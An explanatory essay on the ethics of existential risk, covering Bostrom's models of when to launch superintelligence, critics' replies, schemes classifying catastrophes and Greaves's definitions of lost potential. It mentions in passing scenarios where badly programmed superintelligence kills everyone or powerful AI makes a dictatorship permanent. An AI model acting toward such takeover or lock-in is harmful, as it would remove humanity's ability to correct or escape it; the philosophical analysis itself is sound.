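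*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a pause of this kind for AI. Slowing development adds months of exposure to existing systems, and it makes each new advance less dangerous only if safety research improves in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path and finishes no more than a year late. This lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Those figures depend on a forecasting group's judgments and on the assumption that safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

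## What if only existing people count?

Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety before speed depends on the total view, and he ends the paper by asking what follows from a person-affecting view instead. In practice, such a view counts hardly anyone but people alive today. As Bostrom explains, almost any choice with large effects on the future also changes which sperm meets which egg, and so which people are born. Such a choice therefore makes almost no future person better or worse off.

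If only existing people count, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. The total for eight billion people is 320 billion years of life, compared with 10^18 in Bostrom's later estimate for a long human future on Earth alone. He puts the loss to existing people in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian should therefore regard existential risk as very important, but not so important that it outweighs all other concerns.

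The answer changes if some people alive now might live to enjoy a settled universe. Bostrom thought it rash to put the chance below 1%, given how badly people have forecast technology. A 1% chance of living a billion years is worth ten million years on average, if later years are worth as much as earlier ones. He admitted they might not be, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money. But advanced technology might offer new ways to turn resources into wellbeing, such as by greatly expanding our minds.

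Either a catastrophe or old age would destroy this chance. If the technology were delayed by even a century, almost nobody alive today would live to benefit. The person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying before the technology arrives. Bostrom did not quantify this tradeoff in 2003.

### A risky operation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gives the numbers for one technology, AI far more capable than people. While some writers compare building it to Russian roulette, Bostrom compares it to heart surgery, which may kill the patient but offers many more years to someone who would otherwise die soon. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could bring cures for disease and ageing.

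His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

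(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If all 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be about 67%.

These are averages over very different outcomes. At a 97% risk, everyone dies immediately in 97 cases out of 100, and all the extra years come from the other three.

### How long to wait

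People could also launch later, after more safety research. In the next model, 2.5% of people die each year while they wait, and the risk from launching falls by a fixed proportion each year. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Launching now gives a person a 50% chance of the long life that follows a successful launch. If everyone waits a year, that person has a 97.5% chance of still being alive and the launch then has a 55% chance of success, which makes about 54% overall, so waiting is better. When the risk is 10%, launching now gives a 90% chance and waiting a year gives about 89%, so launching now is better.

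In general, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. When the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% reaches it in about eight months, and one that starts at 50% takes a little over nine years.

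The model also shows how much delay a reduction in risk is worth. When the risk is 20%, removing one percentage point adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy, while each year of delay subtracts about 27 years. Removing one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about six months, compared with ten million years in Bostrom's 2003 calculation.

The case for an early launch is stronger when safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The wait is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

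Bostrom then adds three refinements, each on top of the last. The table gives the best delay in five of his cases. The last row applies his formulas to the simpler choice between launching now and never launching.

| Starting risk and yearly fall | Years of life only | Plus 3% discounting | Plus life twice as good | Plus diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by 50% | 6.8 months | 7.5 months | No delay | 4.4 months |
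| 20%, falling by 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | No delay | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% | No delay | 29.1 years | No delay | 4.4 years |
| 80%, falling by 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| Break-even risk, now or never | 97% | 44% | 72% | 61% |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life expectancy loses much more of its value, so the break-even risk falls by more than half. Some of the waits then become so long that they amount to giving up, because about 85% of the people alive at the start would be dead after 75.8 years at the model's death rate.

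Making life after launch twice as good restores much of the prize. But once the prize is large enough, the chance of reaching it is what matters, and even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify launching immediately if a short wait would improve that chance.

Extra years of life have diminishing returns for most people, who value an extra decade less in a very long life than in a short one. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. This effect makes waiting somewhat more attractive. Bostrom takes its strength from studies in health economics, but those studies concern lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows how people would value extra years after living for more than a thousand.

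### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the model so far, superintelligence is ready to launch and safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom's fuller version has two stages: the years before anyone can build such a system, and a possible pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then test it directly and use its abilities in their work. Progress should then slow as the easy problems run out.

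In his scenarios, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause, and at 25% a year for the following year. This removes nearly half the risk that remains when the system is ready. If the system is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause is 9.4 months for a starting risk of 20% and 1.3 years for one of 50%. It reaches five years only for starting risks of 95% or more.

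If people could also choose how quickly to finish the first stage, then for starting risks of 20% or 50% in this scenario they should skip the five-year approach, build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80%, hurrying is no longer worthwhile.

A breakthrough in anti-ageing medicine would mean fewer deaths in each year of waiting. If death rates fell before launch to the level Bostrom expects afterwards, the best pause in the same scenario with a 50% starting risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Testing the system would also help, by allowing an earlier launch if the results are good and a later one if they are bad. Much of this benefit depends on whether the people in charge would act on a bad result.

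Bostrom does not draw a policy recommendation from this. Nobody controls the timing alone, and a badly designed pause could push development into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban. He thinks a pause works best late in development, when a leading company uses some of its lead to work on safety. Such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

Bostrom does not retract the 2003 conclusion in the 2026 paper. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who might never exist, for future work, and repeats in a footnote his earlier finding that very long delays can be best on that view. The two views give very different answers even with the same inputs. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in the person-affecting model is eight months. On the total view, with a billion-year future at stake and no other dangers, it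 is about 160 years. If other existential risks add up to 0.1% a year, it drops to about 29 years, by which time the launch risk is just under 1%.

### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom present a reckless conclusion and then disown it as the result of a calculation. Häggström holds him responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one to a future that might never come.

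Bostrom answered similar complaints from readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, writing that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the one he would endorse overall. He sees it as one part of a more complex ethics, worth studying separately before combining the parts. Oliver Habryka replied that the paper doesn't stick to conditional claims, since it states flatly that surgery is "the appropriate analogy". That sentence has no condition, although its paragraph begins with one. The researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote the slogans without the assumptions, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

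A deeper objection is that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Kulveit mentions that people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and the world they live in to be one they understand. Bostrom replied that the effects of concern for family roughly cancel, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. He thought AI could help people understand the world, and that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis he had postponed.

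The reply about families works for relatives who are already alive. It doesn't cover children people hope to have later, or the wish that humanity should continue, and neither of these has an obvious counterpart on the side of speed. Leaving them out matters a great deal. One LessWrong reader reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell only from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch dropped from about 19% to 6%. (The same reader found a misprint in the paper: for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, the delay should be about 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

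Habryka also argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a remote chance of immortality. Bostrom countered that governments already come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Habryka accepted this, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

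Häggström adds that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Kulveit similarly complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the odds can inform it whoever decides. But surgery has one patient, who can refuse, while a launch would expose everyone to the risk, including those who had said no.

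The model also ignores how deaths and benefits are distributed. Bostrom notes that one can read the probability of extinction as the expected share of the population that dies. The LessWrong reader who reran the model applied this reading and imagined killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this plan monstrous, although the average is the same as for a 97% risk of killing everyone. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the plan to the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants.

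Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and pointed out that the lottery leaves people far more unequal. These are good reasons to treat the cases differently, but also reasons to think that average lifespan cannot settle the question.

In the model, a successful launch gives everyone a longer life. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the least to lose and the most to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. The argument holds only if the benefits reach them. A LessWrong commenter feared that a few powerful people would align the AI with their own wishes and dominate everyone else for ever, which could be worse than death for the rest. The model does not cover this outcome, because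 the only failure it includes is extinction.

Other readers asked why the only choices were superintelligence or death from old age. Medicine might extend life without superintelligence, and cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains in the hope of later revival, might let people wait. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a slower timetable, but said that longevity research had been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, even though current methods might already work.

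### What existing people should pay for prevention

In Bostrom's model, delay harms existing people, but safety work that causes no delay is extremely valuable to them. Each percentage point removed from the launch risk adds an average of 14 years to each person's life. Even without any life extension, avoiding a one-percentage-point risk of extinction saves an average of nearly five months of life per person.

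Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2025), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that this sort of benefit already justifies much more public spending. They use standard cost-benefit analysis, in which a government compares the price of a safety measure with what its citizens would pay for the reduction in their own risk. They propose a set of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they estimate would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points.

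Suppose such a catastrophe would kill 200 million Americans. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 200,000 American lives on average, at no more than $2 million each. US agencies commonly value preventing a death at around $10 million, so the programme would break even if it reduced the risk by only a fifth as much as Shulman and Thornley expect. The weak point is the estimate of 0.1 points, because nobody can observe how much a measure lowers the chance of an event that has never happened.

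Shulman and Thornley think this case is better suited to democratic politics than one that appeals to the far future. If a government counted every possible future life, it would have to impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject this. A government using cost-benefit analysis would stop spending on safety once further safety costs more than its citizens would pay. Shulman and Thornley expect that such a government would still achieve most of the reduction in existential risk that a strongly longtermist one would.

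In *Prudential Longtermism* (2025), Johan Gustafsson and Petra Kosonen return to a possibility Bostrom raised in 2003, that some people alive today could live for an extremely long time. This might happen through anti-ageing medicine, cryonics or uploading (transferring a mind to a computer). If the chance of such a life is large enough, most of our actions' effect on a living person's expected wellbeing may lie in the far future. A person-affecting view could then lead to longtermism without giving any weight to creating new people.

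For instance, a one-in-a-thousand chance of living a million years adds 1,000 years to a person's life expectancy, or 25 times the 40 years that extinction would otherwise take away. As in the 2003 argument, this gain matters little if later years add almost nothing to a life that is already very long. The route to a long life also affects how much people should hurry. Those who depend on anti-ageing medicine need it before they die, which favours speed, but people whose frozen brains could survive for centuries would have more reason to want slower progress.

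## Which outcomes count besides extinction?

Extinction is the only failure in Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, but his 2013 classification of existential catastrophes has four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. The classes depend on whether humanity reaches technological maturity, what state it is in when it does, and what happens afterwards.

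A technologically mature civilisation could presumably send self-replicating probes to other stars, redesign human biology and build computers that run conscious minds. A civilisation counts as mature if it could develop and use such technologies quickly and easily, whether or not it chooses to.

### The four classes

In this scheme, human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching maturity, as it would if an engineered virus killed everyone this century. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, but Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, and less likely if the great apes die too. The new species might also lack the qualities that make intelligent life worth caring about.

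In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. This could happen in three ways:

- **Unrecovered collapse:** a nuclear war destroys industrial civilisation, and the survivors cannot rebuild it because their ancestors used up the coal and oil that were easy to extract.
- **Plateauing:** a world government blocks new technology, and uses constant surveillance and mind-altering drugs to make its own overthrow impossible.
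- **Recurrent collapse:** civilisation recovers to a certain level, the same cause destroys it again, and the cycle repeats until humanity dies out.

Recurrent collapse needs an unusual cause, one that destroys civilisation everywhere without killing everyone, and does so every time, even though each new civilisation can learn from the last. A long series of collapses is therefore unlikely. If each recovery had a 90% chance of ending in another collapse, the chance of 50 collapses in a row would be about 0.5%.

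In a flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and cannot feasibly fix this later. Bostrom calls one version "unconsummated", in which, for example, machines might replace biological minds but lack consciousness, leaving a rich and busy civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. Less extreme versions have conscious minds that are far less happy than they could have been, or happy minds whose lives lack something else very important.

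In the other version, called "ephemeral", the future starts well, but a defect in how it was set up dooms it to decline. Bostrom described one way this could happen in an appendix to his 2002 paper. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution among them would be fast. Minds that spent resources on play, art or anything else that didn't help them compete would lose ground to those that only competed. The playful minds' share of resources would shrink even if property rights were nearly perfect, and otherwise they might disappear. Taxing their rivals could protect them, but only if no society could gain an advantage by refusing to take part. Bostrom concludes that the only solution may be a "singleton", a world order with a single independent agent at the highest level, such as a democratic world government.

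The fourth class is subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently, for example because aliens with better technology attack. This can look much like an ephemeral realization, since in both cases a good period ends in permanent loss. It counts as subsequent ruination only if the loss was not already inevitable when humanity reached maturity.

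The first years after maturity are a poor guide to whether a future is flawed. A newly mature civilisation would control one planet and perhaps some of its surroundings, and Bostrom estimates that it would need billions of years to reach 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. A future could be modest for its first million years and still be a great success, or go very well for that long and then end in a race that wastes whole galaxies.

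### A contented civilisation without advanced technology

Suppose humanity lives peacefully and fairly for a billion years with roughly nineteenth-century technology. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that Bostrom's scheme classes this future as an existential catastrophe, as it does extinction in a nuclear war. They think many people would find it unintuitive to treat the two as morally equivalent.

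Permanent stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe even if people are happy, because it requires only that humanity never reaches technological maturity. Bostrom accepted a similar implication in 2002, when he wrote that a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster.

His general definition is less clear. It requires that humanity's potential be destroyed, and people who remain free to develop new technology but never do haven't obviously destroyed anything. But elsewhere in the 2013 paper, Bostrom describes the danger as a permanent and drastic "failure" to realise that potential, which would include never using it. A civilisation that could quickly build advanced technology but preferred farming would not count as stagnant, because it would already be mature. It might still be a flawed realization, depending on how good the farming life was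 compared with the alternatives.

The argument for counting the contented civilisation as a catastrophe is that far fewer people would live than could have. By Bostrom's 2013 totals, it would contain 10^16 lives out of a possible 10^32, so on the total view almost all the potential value would be lost.

The contented civilisation is still far better than extinction now, which would also prevent those 10^16 lives, over a million times the number of people alive today. Putting both outcomes in one category doesn't make them equally bad, although Bostrom can be read as saying so when he calls the four classes "of comparable seriousness". If settling space turned out to be impossible, the contented civilisation might achieve a large share of what was ever possible. It would then be hard to defend calling it a catastrophe, even though it would still meet the definition of permanent stagnation.

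The philosopher Phil Torres is another critic. In *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Haydn Belfield argues that many criticisms of Bostrom succeed but that newer accounts, especially Ord's, avoid them. Ord's three kinds of catastrophe are extinction, unrecoverable collapse (no civilisation) and unrecoverable dystopia (a terrible civilisation with little or no value). The contented society still has a civilisation, so it counts as a catastrophe for Ord only if its way of life has little or no value.

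Cremer and Kemp think Ord's account has a similar problem. Ord treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe but doesn't explain why farming, cities or writing would make a good future more likely. The meaning of "little value" also depends on one's moral theory. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia describes a world where everyone permanently lives as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries. A classical utilitarian might have to call even this a dystopia, because most of the possible happiness would be missing.

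### Bostrom's earlier scheme and Ord's

The four names Bostrom used in 2002 were more colourful. A bang is a relatively sudden disaster that causes extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", a society transformed by far more advanced technology. In a shriek, humanity reaches posthumanity but achieves only an extremely narrow part of what was possible and desirable. For example, the first person to upload their mind to a computer might make themselves superintelligent, stop anyone else from doing the same and run the world to suit themselves. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything we value.

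The three schemes match only roughly:

| Bostrom 2013 | Bostrom 2002 | Ord 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Bang, if sudden | Extinction |
| Permanent stagnation | Crunch | Collapse, or dystopia if a terrible civilisation survives |
| Flawed realization, unconsummated | Shriek | Dystopia |
| Flawed realization, ephemeral | Whimper | Depends on how it ends |
| Subsequent ruination | Whimper | Depends on how it ends |

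The 2013 scheme covers a case that the earlier one missed. If birth rates fell until nobody was left, humanity would die out too slowly for the extinction to count as a "bang". It wouldn't count as a "whimper" either, because a whimper can begin only after humanity reaches posthumanity. The 2013 category of "human extinction" includes extinction at any speed.

None of the schemes sorts catastrophes by cause. In 2002 Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks, because it might kill everyone or impose a poor future on the survivors.

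Ord's scheme doesn't depend on technological maturity, so a dystopia can arise at any level of technology. According to the EA Forum's entry, he also divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, such as the one in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people want the dystopia and impose it on the rest. In a desired dystopia, most of the inhabitants want it. An example might be a world of unconscious machines that insist their lives are going well.

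An undesired dystopia is a society that nobody wants but that persists because nobody can escape it by acting alone. In an example from the writer Scott Alexander, a society has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system but obeys for fear of being killed by the others.

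### What happens after maturity

Bostrom's 2002 class of "whimpers" included ruthless competition between digital minds and hostile aliens. He thought the competition might be impossible to stop once it had started, so people might have to prevent it from starting. He was content to leave the problem of hostile aliens to future generations.

In 2013 Bostrom applied the second response to everything a civilisation does after reaching maturity. He holds that people today can influence this later development only by making sure that humanity reaches maturity with the best possible prospects, so in practice they needn't worry about subsequent ruination.

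The value of preventing a catastrophe now still depends on the chance of later ruin. If a civilisation with good prospects had a 50% chance of losing everything soon after maturing, each percentage point of risk removed today would be worth half as much. A small yearly risk could matter far more. At one in a million per year, a future that might have lasted a billion years would last only about a million on average, and the delay worth accepting to remove each percentage point of risk today would be a thousand times shorter.

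Bostrom thinks ruin is unlikely once humanity has reached maturity. A disaster on one planet could not destroy a civilisation with many self-sustaining colonies. Humanity would also have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, superintelligent help in predicting threats, and the means to act against most of them.

His remaining reason is that a mature civilisation may have to be good at global coordination. If civilisations without a singleton always decay, then any civilisation that has avoided a flawed realization must already have solved the coordination problem. But this makes subsequent ruination less likely partly by counting uncoordinated civilisations as flawed realizations instead, which doesn't change their chance of a bad end.

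The colonies might also create new dangers. Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, concludes that spreading through space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls Torres's picture of hostile colonies "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

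Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, makes a related argument that doesn't require colonies to be hostile. Some disasters could spread across a galaxy, including runaway self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything in its path. With hundreds of thousands of independent settlements, even a tiny chance of each one starting such a disaster would add up to a large risk. If 100,000 settlements each had a one-in-a-million chance per century, the galaxy would have about a 37% chance of avoiding such a disaster for a thousand years.

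A commenter on Stone's post replied that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could reduce the risk of total extinction to zero, although a disaster might still destroy most of the future's value. However, vacuum decay would spread at the speed of light, so it would eventually catch even these probes unless the expansion of the universe carried them out of reach.

Stone thinks only extremely widespread and effective government could prevent such disasters. If that is right, a civilisation that spread through space without one would be doomed from the start, and its fate would be what Bostrom calls an ephemeral realization. The people who decide how settlement begins could then act to prevent this, even if they live before humanity reaches technological maturity.

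### Which classes need a value judgement

Bostrom describes the first two classes as descriptive, because an observer needs no view about what makes a future good to tell whether humanity died out early or never reached maturity. The other two are normative, because deciding whether a mature civilisation is dismally flawed, or had good prospects to lose, requires a value judgement. He compares the concept of existential risk to that of democracy. A black hole plainly isn't a democracy, but some cases can't be classified without taking a position on values.

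Most people would agree that some futures are flawed, such as one where a few people live miserably in a ruined ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused. Other cases are more controversial. Bostrom suggests that if helping wild animals matters greatly, a mature civilisation that left them to suffer might count as a flawed realization. A world of unconscious machines would be a catastrophe according to many moral theories, but perhaps not according to one that focuses on preventing suffering.

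In the 2002 paper, Bostrom points out that even a smooth transition to posthumanity could be a shriek. If a desirable future is one that includes as many of the people alive today as possible, a transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, because nearly all of them would have died by then. He leaves open whether to define "desirable" this way.

Uncertainty about values can create risk. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that seemed ideal but was badly flawed.

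An existential catastrophe is not bad by definition, and Bostrom describes a case in which one would be beneficial because it prevents a worse one. For example, a world government might permanently halt technology at a comfortable level when someone would otherwise certainly have released a plague that killed everyone. The halt would still be permanent stagnation, but it would be much better than extinction.

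Even a flawed realization can be good in itself, because whether its flaws are dismal depends on how much better the future could have been. A civilisation of a trillion happy people would be a flawed realization if it could have had a trillion times as many people who were just as happy.

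## What does it mean to lose potential?

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential, but neither explains exactly what potential is. Ord left it open on purpose, according to Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. The lack of a precise definition hardly matters for extinction, but it matters a great deal for disasters that people might still reverse with enough luck.

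### A dictatorship with a way out

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins harvests for decades and everybody dies. Bostrom's definition places the existential catastrophe at the takeover, whereas a definition limited to extinction would place it at the eruption. Bostrom's placement seems right, because by the time of the eruption the regime had long since deprived humanity of nearly everything it could have had, and something was bound to kill everyone eventually.

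Now suppose there is a slight chance of escape. The takeover still seems to be an existential catastrophe, because people have much the same reasons to prevent it as before. But if humanity does escape, the loss of potential wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential is not all-or-nothing. They define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction ...", where value means whatever we care about and want in the world.

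For example, suppose humanity has a 60% chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise gets nothing. The expected value is 60. A dictatorship then takes over, leaving a 99% chance of a future worth 2 and a 1% chance that humanity regains its earlier prospects. The expected value is now 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 60, or about 2.6. About 96% of the expected value has been lost, so the takeover is a catastrophe whether or not anyone ever escapes. But the best possible future is still worth 100.

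If the way out later closes, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a second catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value disappears. In this example, though, expected value falls only from 2.6 to 2, or about 22%. Their verdict depends on life under the regime being worth almost nothing. If it were worth 0.1 instead of 2, closing the way out would remove about 86% of the remaining expected value.

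### Three readings of "potential"

Ord returned to the word "potential" five years later in *The Precipice*. In a 2024 survey of definitions in the journal *The Monist*, Greaves considers three things the word could mean.

One reading of "potential" is the value of the best future that remains possible. On this reading, the dictatorship destroys no potential, since the best possible future is still worth 100. Greaves adds that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity. Counting only realistic possibilities would make the definition rely on probabilities, because a realistic possibility is one that is probable enough.

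In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Kritika Maheshwari raises a related problem. If our potential is the set of all futures open to us, it includes futures full of genocide and mass suffering, and extinction would be bad partly because it rules those out. Maheshwari suggests counting only the good futures, or saying that extinction is bad because it stops us fulfilling our positive potential. Either change avoids this implication, but leaves open whether we lose potential when a good future becomes very unlikely but remains possible.

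Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity acted as well as it could. This is close to what people mean by a child's potential. Greaves rejects this definition because what makes many existential catastrophes catastrophic is that nobody expects humanity to act well afterwards. If everyone in the dictatorship acted as well as possible, the dictators would presumably step down, and the expected value would return to at least 60. One could assume that only the regime's subjects act well, but that would require a rule about whose behaviour to idealise.

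The remaining reading is that potential is just expected value. This gives the right answer about the dictatorship, but it makes the word "potential" redundant, and Greaves would leave that word out of the official definition.

Defining potential as expected value gives up part of the word's ordinary meaning. A free and capable humanity that was almost certain to waste its chances would have great potential in the everyday sense but a low expected value. Convergence Analysis distinguishes such a future, in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well, from an existential catastrophe. Under an expected-value definition, the only way to preserve this distinction is to point out that no particular event caused the loss.

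### Why not count the value actually lost?

An existential catastrophe could be defined more simply, without reference to expectations, as any event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves thinks this is a reasonable option. Its main drawback is that nobody could be sure at the time whether a catastrophe had happened. Just after the takeover in the example, observers could say only that it was 99% likely to be a catastrophe, though they would still have had strong reason to prevent it.

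It also has the odd consequence that helping somebody across the road could be an existential catastrophe. Your help slightly changes who meets whom and so who is born, and one of those people might set up a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds this a little strange but harmless, because refusing to help could just as easily lead to the same result, so nobody has a reason to stop helping.

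One way to exclude the road-crossing is to count only the harm that is part of the event itself. That works fairly well for a tsunami, whose victims die in it, but fails for extinction, where nearly all the loss lies in the centuries that would have followed. Another way is to require that the loss was reasonably predictable, but this is already close to a definition based on expected value, which Greaves adopts.

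Her test compares the event with extinction. Let V be the value of the world, C the event in question, and X the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X]),

where E means expected value and α is a large fraction. In words, the event must lower expected value by more than a large fraction of what painless extinction would take away. Greaves suggests 90% for α, but says 50% would also be reasonable. If extinction has a value of 0, the takeover lowers expected value by 57.4, which is more than 90% of 60, so it passes the stricter test.

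The comparison with extinction improves on the 2015 wording, which used only the term "expected value". If happy aliens elsewhere contribute 1,000 units whatever happens to us, the takeover lowers the expected value of the world from 1,060 to about 1,003, a loss of only 5%. When we measure value relative to extinction, the aliens' 1,000 units cancel out and the loss is 96% again.

However, the test works only if extinction would be very bad. Some people think suffering matters so much more than happiness, or that humans do so much harm to other animals, that our extinction would be an improvement. If the future is worth −10 compared with extinction, the right-hand side of the inequality is −9 when α is 90%. An event that changes nothing would then pass the test, since 0 is greater than −9. Greaves accepts that people with such views need a different benchmark and leaves open what it should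 be.

### Causing a catastrophe and discovering one

The phrase "given C" involves another, less obvious choice. Greaves illustrates it with a case she calls Secret Lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it within a few decades. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. If the public then finds out, is the discovery an existential catastrophe?

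Suppose humanity's prospects are worth 60 under a regime that people can overthrow and 2 under a permanent one. Before the discovery, the public thinks there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, so the expected value on their evidence is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 2 = 54.2.

**Conditioning** treats the discovery as evidence. It discards every world in which the discovery doesn't happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest. People are much more likely to find proof of permanence in worlds where the regime is permanent, so the chance of permanence rises, say to 99%. The expected value falls to about 2.6. The discovery is an existential catastrophe by this method, although it did nothing to strengthen the regime.

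**Counterfactual imaging** instead evaluates the discovery by what it would bring about. It holds the past fixed and moves the probability of each possible world without the discovery to the worlds that would have resulted if the discovery had happened. A permanent regime stays permanent but people now know the truth, while a temporary regime stays temporary but people now have misleading evidence. So the chance of permanence is still 10%, the expected value is still 54.2, and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

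The distinction comes from decision theory, where it underlies a dispute about Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a fortune in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that you would also take a second box with a small prize. Taking only the closed box is excellent evidence that the fortune is there but doesn't cause it to be there, so people who care about what their choice causes take both boxes.

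Greaves prefers imaging because it distinguishes a catastrophe from evidence of one. She doesn't think this matters much in practice. Even if the discovery counted as a catastrophe, people couldn't make bad news about the regime less likely without also making good news less likely, so they would have no reason to stop investigating.

### Whose probabilities?

Greaves applies conditioning or imaging to probabilities that an observer already has. This avoids two problems with a simpler definition, on which a catastrophe happens whenever somebody's estimate of the future drops sharply. Under that definition, a bad day, or even a tingle in the little finger, could be an existential catastrophe if it made a person despair of humanity. Extinction would not be one, since nobody would be left to revise an estimate.

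She favours evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. Different people have different evidence, so whether an event is an existential catastrophe can depend on who is judging, and when. It can also depend on how they describe the event. Suppose that, before the takeover in Secret Lock-in, the evidence gave any new dictatorship a 10% chance of being permanent. Described as "a dictatorship takes over", the event lowers the expected value from 60 to 54.2, which is far too small a drop to count as an existential catastrophe. Described as "a permanent dictatorship takes over", it lowers the expected value to 2. The description gives the intuitive verdict only if it includes the dictatorship's permanence, which nobody outside the inner circle knew about.

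Greaves raises a further difficulty with catastrophes that people already know about. If a dictatorship became permanent in 2010 and everyone has known it since, evidence from 2023 already includes that fact, so supposing it true again does not lower our estimate of humanity's potential. She suggests judging the catastrophe by the evidence available before it happened. She also compares the puzzle to an old one in the philosophy of science, about how facts that scientists already know can support a new theory. An answer to that puzzle would probably work here too.

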